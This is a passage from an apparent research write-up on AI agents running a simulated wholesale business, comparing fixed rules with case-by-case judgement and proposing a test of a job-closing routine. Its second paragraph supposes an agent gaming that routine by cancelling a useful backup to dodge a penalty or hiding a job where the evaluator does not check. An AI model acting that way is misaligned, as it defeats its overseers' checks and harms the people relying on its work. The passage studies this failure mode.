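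Fixed habits can also reduce profit. While developing the wholesaler's instructions, the researchers replaced case-by-case decisions about protection with a rule to protect every customer from the first day, and they limited stock levels. Average profit rose by about $10,600 in periods when customers reacted to poor deliveries, but fell by about $9,300 in normal ones. When the researchers allowed exceptions for clearly uneconomic purchases, the agent went back to switching protection on and off, and the average result across all conditions was a loss of $4,473. These averages come from a few runs of one simulated business, but they show that a rule with exceptions can fail because the agent has to predict correctly when an exception is safe.

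A closing routine could go wrong in similar ways. An agent might cancel a useful nightly backup to avoid the penalty, or move a job to a place the evaluator does not check. The routine also does not help with a corrupted ledger, because the corruption leaves no pending job to list. Forecasting is still necessary to decide which jobs are worth keeping and to recognise harm that leaves no job behind.

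The simulation to 30 June could test this argument as well as guardrails. Researchers would train one copy of an agent to forecast late effects and another to follow the closing routine, then count how many files each copy lost and how many useful jobs it cancelled.
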